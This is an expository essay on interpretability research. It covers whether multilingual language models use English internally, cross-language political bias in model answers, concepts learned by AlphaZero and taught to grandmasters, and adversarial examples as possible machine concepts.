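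In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued for a more English-centred view. They had four newer models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the lens showed each word's English equivalent at an intermediate layer. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four, and 41% in Aya 23, which its developers trained on 23 languages. The English equivalent generally appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" and "of".

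Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Even when a model was writing in French, a direction computed from English sentences generally worked better than one computed from French sentences. They argue that the two would have worked about equally well if the models' concepts were neutral between languages. But the models may instead process English more reliably, so English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction both languages share.

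### A shared space or an English one

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines parts of both views. It proposes that inputs with similar meanings produce similar activations in a model, whatever form the inputs take, and that researchers can partly read these activations as words in the model's main training language. The name comes from a theory that one region of the brain brings together knowledge from the different senses.

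Their comparison of models suggests that the lean towards English comes from the training text. Llama 3's middle layers were closer to English words when it processed Chinese, while those of Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese words when it processed English. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no clearly dominant language, and the lens mostly produced meaningless symbols. Yet in all three models, an English sentence and its Chinese translation had more similar activations than two unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

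A shared space can develop without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all of them). In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. Very small four-layer models did not show this pattern.

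In 2025, researchers at Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a multilingual representation, with English as the default output. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active each time, including some for smallness and some for opposites. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. (They had to make the new features about six times as strong as normal, so the result doesn't show that the model ordinarily works in exactly this way.) But the features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

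If that is right, the English that the lens shows may reflect which words the model is about to produce more than what it represents. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found further evidence for this in three models. They took prompts that a model translated well and copied the activations at the final token into its processing of prompts that it translated badly. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying layer 16 from a translation into English often switched the output to English. This worked equally well when the activations came from a different sentence, so they carried the language but not yet the meaning. From layer 17, copying from the same sentence worked better. Particular languages other than English were settled only around layer 24.

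The same thing happened with multiple-choice questions about a passage. Copying activations from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying activations from a different question never gave accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's internal language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied three methods to the same activations and got three different mixtures of languages. One of the methods, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from its middle layers. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because this training would tend to hide any use of English in those layers.

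The sharing may also be uneven. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that four models used shared mechanisms for grammar across fifteen languages, but that these transferred best between languages with similar structures.

Words like "flower" and "small" have obvious translations, which makes them good test items but also means they can't show what happens when languages divide up meanings differently. The Arabic word "qalb" means "heart" and has an older sense of change or transformation. Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic features in one of their models that connected the two. A model that treated "qalb" exactly like the English "heart" would lose this connection, and a test that used only words like "flower" wouldn't detect the loss.

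### What models write about political figures

Political words are a harder case, because two people can agree on how to translate "freedom fighter" and still disagree about who is one. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models on 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

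Asking a model directly for its opinion tends to give inconsistent results, so the researchers asked it only to describe the person, as in "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" (0) to "very positive" (1). Claude rated its own description as neutral (0.5).

They also tagged each figure with the causes he or she supported or opposed, and averaged the scores for each tag. They then corrected for some tags and some languages getting higher scores in general. Suppose that supporters of environmentalism average 0.70 in French and 0.62 across all six languages, and that French scores are 0.03 higher than average across all tags. The corrected score for French would be 0.70 − 0.62 − 0.03 = 0.05, so French answers would be slightly more favourable to environmentalists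 than answers in the other languages.

When prompted in English, French or Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and the environment. In Arabic they were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets, in Chinese to supporters of China, and in Russian to critics of the West.

Models from different regions differed in broadly similar ways, so the largest contrasts appeared when language and region changed together. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

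Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Baidu's leaned more towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's more towards the United States and Europe.

Buyl and colleagues do not call any of the models biased, because they doubt that there is a neutral position to measure from. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from how it rated them rather than how it wrote them. A model that rates ordinary praise as neutral would seem less favourable to everyone it praised. The corrections remove such a tendency if it is general, but not if it applies only to certain causes.

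Similar overall scores can also hide cultural differences. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 completed sentences with stereotypes 43.4% of the time in English and 44.8% in Swahili, a difference that could be due to chance. But the stereotypes sometimes differed. In one example, the prompt asked what people would think of a successful woman. The English answer was that she was bossy or difficult, and the Swahili answer was that perhaps she had been lucky or had help. For a successful man, both answers were that he was intelligent and capable. The researchers also applied the logit lens to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to see where processing in the two languages diverged, but results from that model can't explain GPT-5.2's answers.

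### How an outlook gets into a model

A model's outlook could come from the text it first learns to predict, from later training that shapes it into an assistant, or from instructions given when it is used. The later training often includes people's ratings of answers and principles written by the developer. Buyl and colleagues compared finished models from different countries, and say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. Such a comparison can't separate the first two sources, because companies in different countries usually differ in both.

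The best way to test the effect of training text is to change only the text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, using Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese. They trained copies further on Chinese news articles scripted by the government, on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same English-language training as an assistant.

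Almost 80% of the time, a copy of the model trained on only 6,400 scripted news articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. So the effect depended on the content of the added Chinese text, not just on the amount.

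Scripted news also appears in real training data. In CulturaX, a large public collection, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with scripted or state-selected articles, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political topics, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could also complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from these articles, which suggests that the articles were in their training data. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

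Commercial models behaved as these findings would suggest. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, but chose the two answers about equally often when it was not. Among 37 other countries, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's main language than in English when the country's press was less free. This last result is only a correlation, and countries with a less free press may differ in other ways.

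Researchers can study the later training by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crossed the border, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a model that tended to pick the first option would not appear to favour a country.

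The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was close to neutral towards China, but for the chat version the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. No other model ended up clearly favouring China. In six of the seven pairs, later training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's region, against China for Western companies and towards it for Chinese ones. A split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight.

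Bladon and Bent's conclusion that geopolitical bias comes from later training and not from the original text seems too strong. They acknowledge that base models may have biases that a choice between A and B does not reveal, and Waight and colleagues showed that changing the text can change a model's answers. The text may also have affected Bladon and Bent's own results, since all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, though most of the shifts were small. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, all seven would have moved towards China only one time in 128. It seems that both kinds of training matter, and that later training can have a much larger effect, at least in Qwen.

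The comparison treats later training as a single step. It doesn't show whether Alibaba's raters, its written principles or its example answers were responsible, or whether anyone intended the result.

Instructions are the easiest source to test, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. Agency FAPESP, a Brazilian news service, describes the work of researchers who call models "ideological chameleons" because they adapt their political answers to the user. The researchers suggest asking explicitly for arguments on both sides. Developers can also influence a model's answers. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic.

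The language of a prompt is also chosen at the time of use, but it affects the answer because of what the model has already learned. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models encoded which language they were processing from the early layers onward. If the middle layers instead used shared concepts and carried no information about the language, a question in Chinese and its English translation should get the same answer in different words. A model could use the language as a clue about who is likely to be writing. In its training text, the answer to a question in Chinese about Xi Jinping was probably written by someone in China, where the state controls what people can publish. On this explanation, the model has one set of concepts and uses them to predict what different groups of people would say.

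### Biased answers and biased concepts

The main objection to drawing conclusions about concepts from these studies is that a biased answer shows only a tendency to speak in a certain way. A government press officer may call a march a riot and a journalist may call it a protest, even if they have the same concept of a riot. The press officer might agree in private that the march was peaceful.

Some apparent biases come from a model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given. A model that agrees with everything would look anti-American if researchers only asked whether America was to blame for a dispute. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore also asked about each statement with the countries swapped. If the model agrees with both versions, the two answers cancel out. With this correction, every model, including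 the American ones, was still more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. The developer's country, the language and the topic had roughly equal effects. A habit of agreeing therefore doesn't fully explain the differences, but they could still be differences only in how the models talk.

Measured bias also depends on the test. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to questions that openly involve stereotypes with a test of which words a model associates with which groups. Of the categories tested, age showed the least bias on the first test and the most on the second. A model may have learned not to state a stereotype while still making the association. Earlier research on truth directions is another reason for caution, because a model trained to play Darwin gave false answers in character while the reading from its truth probe barely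 changed.

The objection seems right for concepts like "aircraft" or "border". A model that always sides with one country in a dispute over a downed aircraft doesn't have a different concept of an aircraft. The objection is less convincing for concepts like "democracy", because having the concept partly involves knowing which countries count as democracies. When the copy of Llama 2 trained on scripted news described China as a democracy, it might have had different beliefs about China, a habit of praising it, or a different concept of democracy.

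Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by describing an imaginary country with one ruling party, no competitive national elections and a censored press, without mentioning China, and asking the model whether the country is a democracy. If the answer is no, the model probably has the usual concept and makes an exception for China. If the answer is yes for any country that fits the description, in both Chinese and English, the model's concept has probably changed. Researchers could also check whether the model's activations group the imaginary country with democracies or autocracies. The studies of political answers described here ran neither test.

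The difference may not be limited to China. When Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about other governments, several were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This could reflect a more general idea of what makes a government good, or the friendly coverage that Russia and North Korea receive in Chinese media.

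A developer's viewpoint is most likely to enter a concept when the developer's rules decide what counts as correct. Suppose one company trains its model to label instructions for picking locks as harmful, and another company doesn't. The two models could have the same factual knowledge about lock picking and still label the instructions differently. If each model learned the word "harmful" only from its company's rules, the word would mean something closer to "against this company's policy". Most models also learn the word from ordinary writing, so they may use it for both the ordinary concept and the company's.

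## Chess strategies learned without human games

Language models learn words like "democracy" and "harmful" from people, so it is hard to tell which of their concepts would make sense without us. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clearer case because it learned chess without seeing human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, played against itself, and became stronger than any human player. People invented chess and designed the network, but nobody told AlphaZero that a queen is worth more than a knight. If it has concepts that people lack, the remaining question is whether people could learn them.

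AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search tries out promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the moves the search favours and its estimate matches the result of the game.

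### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at many stages of its training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes AlphaZero as an ideal test, because human-like features in other networks might come from human data.

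McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a formula that turns a position into a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "king safety" can take many values. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written human knowledge into its rules for scoring positions. The researchers wrote another 116. They applied the formulas to positions from human games and trained linear probes to predict these numbers from the network's activations. They used up to 100,000 positions per concept for training and tested the probes on others.

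They also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, to check that AlphaZero had learned the information. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. Later in training, accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten of the network's twenty layers and then levelled off.

Because a probe can detect information that a network never uses, the researchers also checked which concepts helped to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, helped after only 2,000 steps. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) mattered much more from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the value that AlphaZero implicitly gave each piece was close to the one in beginners' books, where a knight is worth three pawns and a queen nine. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion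 and one of the researchers, compared games between different versions before he had seen these results. He also thought that AlphaZero had first come to understand material and then king safety. (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes another way to study use, which is to measure how much the moves a network favours would raise or lower each concept's value.)

AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from that of human players. At first it gave all 20 legal opening moves about the same probability, and it narrowed them down as it improved. In the earliest recorded human games, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players took up other openings over the following centuries.

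A program with no body, language or human teachers learned to track king safety, which is good evidence that the concept does not depend on having any of these. King safety matters only because losing the king ends the game, so the concept depends on the rules of chess, but apparently not on who is playing.

AlphaZero's network only partly matched human concepts. Its match with Stockfish's measure of threats at first improved with training, then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. When the researchers split the network's activations into patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The unexplained patterns might have been concepts that people lacked, or familiar ones that nobody had thought to test.

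### Finding a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught to another player, who can then use it to solve new problems. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

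The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, one slightly weaker, chose different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned the better move late in its training. For each position, the program's search provided a best line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) and several worse ones. The researchers then looked for a list of weights that gave the best line a higher score than the worse lines at every step.

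Suppose there are three activations per position, and that the two lines produce these after one move and after two:

best line: (2, 1, 3), then (3, 1, 4)

worse line: (2, 2, 1), then (1, 1, 2)

The weights (0, 0, 0.5) give the best line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the worse line scores of 0.5 and 1, so the best line is ahead by 1 each time. The weights (0.5, −1, 0) would give the same lead, but the method chooses the first list because its weights have a smaller sum when signs are ignored. This rule tends to set many weights to zero and so leave out activations that are irrelevant to the plan. The real method compared the best line with worse lines that branched off at different points. It also allowed for plans that work by preventing something, in which case the best line should have the lower score.

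Many of the resulting directions were of little interest, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more with this training than with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

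The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main patterns in the activations for each. They then tried to rebuild the concept's direction from each set of patterns. Suppose the direction is (1, 2, 2). If the human games supply only the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the closest match is (1, 2, 0), with a squared error of 4. If AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the closest match is (0, 2, 2), with a squared error of 1. The novelty score is 4 − 1 = 3. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

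### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each player studied three or four concepts. They tried to solve four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions with the lines it had calculated, and then tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or last stage. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

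| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king a little weaker. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for only a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing.

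Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads White to give up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it is not obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. In both, White improves the position of a piece while preparing an unusual sacrifice, but the researchers warn that such descriptions may leave a lot out. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

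### Did they learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of how much the average might vary by chance) of only 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other results, because 13 whole-number changes with that average, eight of them rises and two of them falls, must have a standard error of at least 0.3.

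The grandmaster study also had no comparison group, although the researchers had checked whether random positions would teach the student networks just as well. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions to any set of difficult puzzles might have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. That is reasonable, though the players might still have learned something about AlphaZero's general style. Kramnik, one of the four, had already studied its games closely.

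*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared three ways of teaching people two basic chess tactics. All three groups received recommended moves, but one also received a useful explanation, another an empty explanation and the third none. A similar study of AlphaZero's concepts could have half the players study puzzles for one concept and the other half study equally hard puzzles for other concepts, then give both groups the same test. The main difficulty would be finding enough sufficiently skilled players.

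Even if the players did improve on the right puzzles, they might have learned to find certain moves without grasping the concept. The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have memorised the answers. The researchers also marked a correct move as wrong if the player's notes gave incorrect reasons for it, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation. But a rule of thumb such as "consider quiet moves that gain space" might have been enough for some of the puzzles.

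A harder test would include positions where the concept seems to apply but does not. For example, the queen sacrifice might lose because Black's pawn has not moved. Players who understood the concept should notice this, but those who had learned only to imitate AlphaZero's style might play the sacrifice anyway. Researchers could also ask players to sort unlabelled positions by concept and compare their groups with AlphaZero's.

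The marking may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. In an earlier stage, one player disagreed with AlphaZero's choice to force an immediate draw in a position where a person could have played on at no risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero had only faced opponents as strong as itself, and its training gave it no reason to prefer a draw that was hard for the other side to find. What counts as a good move for AlphaZero therefore reflects its own situation as a player, although people can easily understand that situation.

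### Chess with the pieces shuffled

A concept learned from ordinary games might be narrower than it seems. Chess960 is a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so players cannot rely on memorised openings. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without any search. Unlike AlphaZero, this network learned from positions in people's online games, which Stockfish had scored, so it is weaker evidence of what a network would learn without people.

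Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six concepts, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, an advanced square where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions. Probes using a method adapted from Schut and colleagues identified knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. For control of the centre, their accuracy fell less, from 77.2% to 72.9%. Across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, the drop ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points and averaged about 8, although Lomasov and colleagues describe it as 10–20%.

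They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an understanding of the concepts. Its play partly supports this, because it falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. The probes are weaker evidence. A probe trained on ordinary chess might pick up details of ordinary positions unrelated to the concept, and then fail in Chess960 even if the network represents the concept in both games. Probes trained only on Chess960 did not do well either, but they had just 40 positions per concept to learn from.

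Accuracy also fell from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as "alien". But a network might use a familiar concept to choose a move and then stop representing it, because the last layers only have to output the move. McGrath and colleagues similarly found that AlphaZero represented the balance between different types of pieces in early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs. This concept had almost no influence on AlphaZero's estimate of the result.

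Nobody seems to have tested whether the grandmasters can use what they learned from AlphaZero in games with a shuffled starting position. If they learned a general strategy, they should be able to, at least where the same kinds of weakness arise.

### Learning from machines with a comparison group

Few researchers have used superhuman chess programs to teach people, according to *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The best later evidence comes from a simpler game in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of circles, where each link between circles gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people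 tended to avoid losses.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Players in later generations could choose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They saw each candidate's score but not whether it was a machine. Every puzzle was new, so copying a particular solution would not help.

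In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people in every later generation used it. In the other six, people learned it but later generations lost it. About 30–50% of the people in each generation after the machines described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the populations without machines.

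This experiment has the comparison group and the explanations in words that the grandmaster study lacked, but its strategy was much less novel. People already accept a loss now for a larger gain later, for example when they pay for a training course to get a better job. They had only failed to apply the idea to this game.

Go players have had longer to learn from AI. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found people played better after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. When this "tension" is high, a move in one area can affect several others. Tension peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level, close to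 that of a strong Go program.

The rise had already begun after 2008, when weaker programs were improving, and there was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. The players may have learned to manage more unsettled areas at once, but the measurements do not show that they acquired a new concept. Their mistakes still became more common as fights built up, while the programs' error rates stayed low.

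### Unavailable but attainable

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons, so they already knew or could work out some of what AlphaZero was doing. They may also have known the concepts in the puzzles they missed, since a player can know a concept and not think of it in a particular position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely on principles such as protecting the king early, which influence what they look for. AlphaZero did not learn these principles from anyone and more readily plays moves that go against them.

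Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and that giving up a queen can sometimes be worthwhile, but the way AlphaZero combined these ideas in the bishop puzzle seems to have been new. Schut and colleagues also found that the concept's direction was statistically related to those for two human concepts, "space" (how much of the board a player controls) and "recapture". The concept was therefore probably not available to the grandmaster as a single idea but could be learned, because the grandmaster already knew the parts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts, and this concept might deserve one.

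The grandmasters' results suggest that people can understand a concept without a machine's point of view, even if it arose without human data and the best human players did not already use it.

The study could not have shown how common unattainable concepts are, because its first filter was designed to remove any concept that another network could not learn from examples. The filter removed 97.6% of concepts, but this is not a measure of how many are unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement that the student network not already know the concept, so many of the rejected concepts may have been too easy. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* says the field depends on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to networks' behaviour. The study supports this conjecture only weakly, because the concepts the four grandmasters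 learned had already passed a teachability test.

Passing the test did not guarantee that people could learn a concept, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of network. The two concepts on which the grandmasters' scores fell might be examples, but each stage had only four puzzles, so the drops could easily be due to chance. Researchers could look for concepts that a student network learns quickly but many strong players fail to learn, even with plenty of time and examples. They would then need to check whether the players didn't understand the concept or understood it but couldn't calculate far enough ahead to use it.

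## Machine distinctions that have no human word

Because the grandmaster study kept only teachable concepts, it was unlikely to find any that people can't grasp. Image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, have produced stranger candidates for such concepts. For example, a network called GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. When researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, people still saw a panda, but the network labelled the picture a gibbon, with more confidence than it had given to "panda".

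Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. The noise might trigger a malfunction unrelated to gibbons, or it might contain a pattern that photographs of gibbons really share but people cannot see.

### Patterns that people cannot see

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that such patterns are real. They started with small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and cats. They changed each photograph very slightly until a trained network put it in a class they had picked at random, then labeled it with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, who might see a dog labeled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these altered photographs alone. It correctly classified about 63% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing.

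The visible content of the training pictures matched the labels only by chance, so the new network must have learned mostly from the faint changes. Since this helped it recognise cats in ordinary photographs, those photographs must contain similar patterns. In a harder version, every picture of one class got the same wrong label. Anything visible would have misled the network, but it still scored about 44%.

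These networks were therefore using a real distinction that people cannot see. People may still be able to understand it, just as they can understand that some flowers have ultraviolet markings visible to bees but not to humans. A botanist with the right camera can describe those markings, but it is much harder to say what the faint patterns in the photographs consist of.

People also see differences that networks do not detect. Metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to us, such as pure yellow and a yellow mixture of red and green. In a 2023 study, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activations for an ordinary picture or sound, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. When they used a late layer, people often could not recognise the result, although the network responded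 to it much as it did to the original.

A network that treats coloured static as an elephant ignores much of what people notice about elephants. This doesn't show that it has a concept people lack, just as our failure to tell the two yellows apart doesn't give us a concept that a spectrometer lacks. The metamers that people found hardest to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks, so much of what each network ignores seems peculiar to it.

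Feather and colleagues made the metamers more recognisable by changing the networks, but could not remove the mismatch. They tested leading networks of the time, including some trained without labels. Neither study shows whether the large models of 2026, which learn from pictures and text together, rely on similar patterns.

### Stand-ins for concepts

The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he argues that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which work like concepts in some tasks but fail in others. One picture-generating network had units that produced trees, and the trees disappeared when researchers switched these units off. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to the pictures. Someone with a concept of a bedroom would not treat smudges as part of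 one, so Boge thinks the network had learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

He makes a similar argument about adversarial examples. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive who had put on a little make-up, we would think something had gone wrong with the officer's ability to recognise people, not that the officer had alien concepts.

The comparison assumes that a change is small if it looks small to us. But the Chinese characters for "big" (大) and "dog" (犬) differ by one short stroke, which someone who can't read Chinese might easily miss, and a reader who responds to that stroke is not malfunctioning. Ilyas and colleagues likewise pointed out that the patterns seemed fragile by a standard of similarity that people had chosen. Boge requires concepts to connect with one another in meaningful ways, so he may still be right that the networks lacked them. But a network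 can draw a useful distinction without such connections.

Boge's main concern is that a network might succeed because it has found something real and important that no researcher has a concept for. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer. Researchers often compare Hans to networks that succeed by using irrelevant clues, the opposite of Boge's case.

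His examples from physics show why this would be hard to notice. A network called SciNet learned to predict the position of a swinging pendulum after compressing its earlier positions into three numbers. One number tracked how quickly the swing dies away, another how strongly the pendulum returns to the centre, and the third did almost nothing. The researchers could tell what the numbers represented because they already knew which quantities to plot them against.

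In another study, physicists trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the simulated events so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished its events from ordinary ones. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance, so it must have been relying on information about the mass. But physicists can remove a quantity this way only if they have thought of it. Similarly, if SciNet had used a quantity unknown to physics, the researchers would have had no known quantity to plot its three numbers against.

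Boge added that the problem is worse when the network cannot explain itself. Language models can at least try to.

### The case for new words

The Google DeepMind researchers John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim want people and machines to develop a shared vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they mention a surprising move that AlphaGo made in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move may have been based on a general idea that people have no name for.

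Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think a good new word would be specific enough to be informative but general enough to be useful in many situations, as "doomscroll" is. People could also combine it with existing words. A new word might also discourage researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. For example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a review was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

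They answer four objections:

- *Larger models will come to share our concepts anyway.* They reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but that it will probably widen as models surpass us.
- *We already have enough words, because we can describe anything new with a longer phrase.* They accept that this may be possible but think it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".
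- *A complete map of a network's features and circuits would explain everything.* They doubt that such maps can keep up with growing models. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm, and this was not enough to understand it.
- *We should aim for an exact account of the mechanism, without simplifying.* They reply that nobody would explain a network atom by atom, so every useful account leaves something out.

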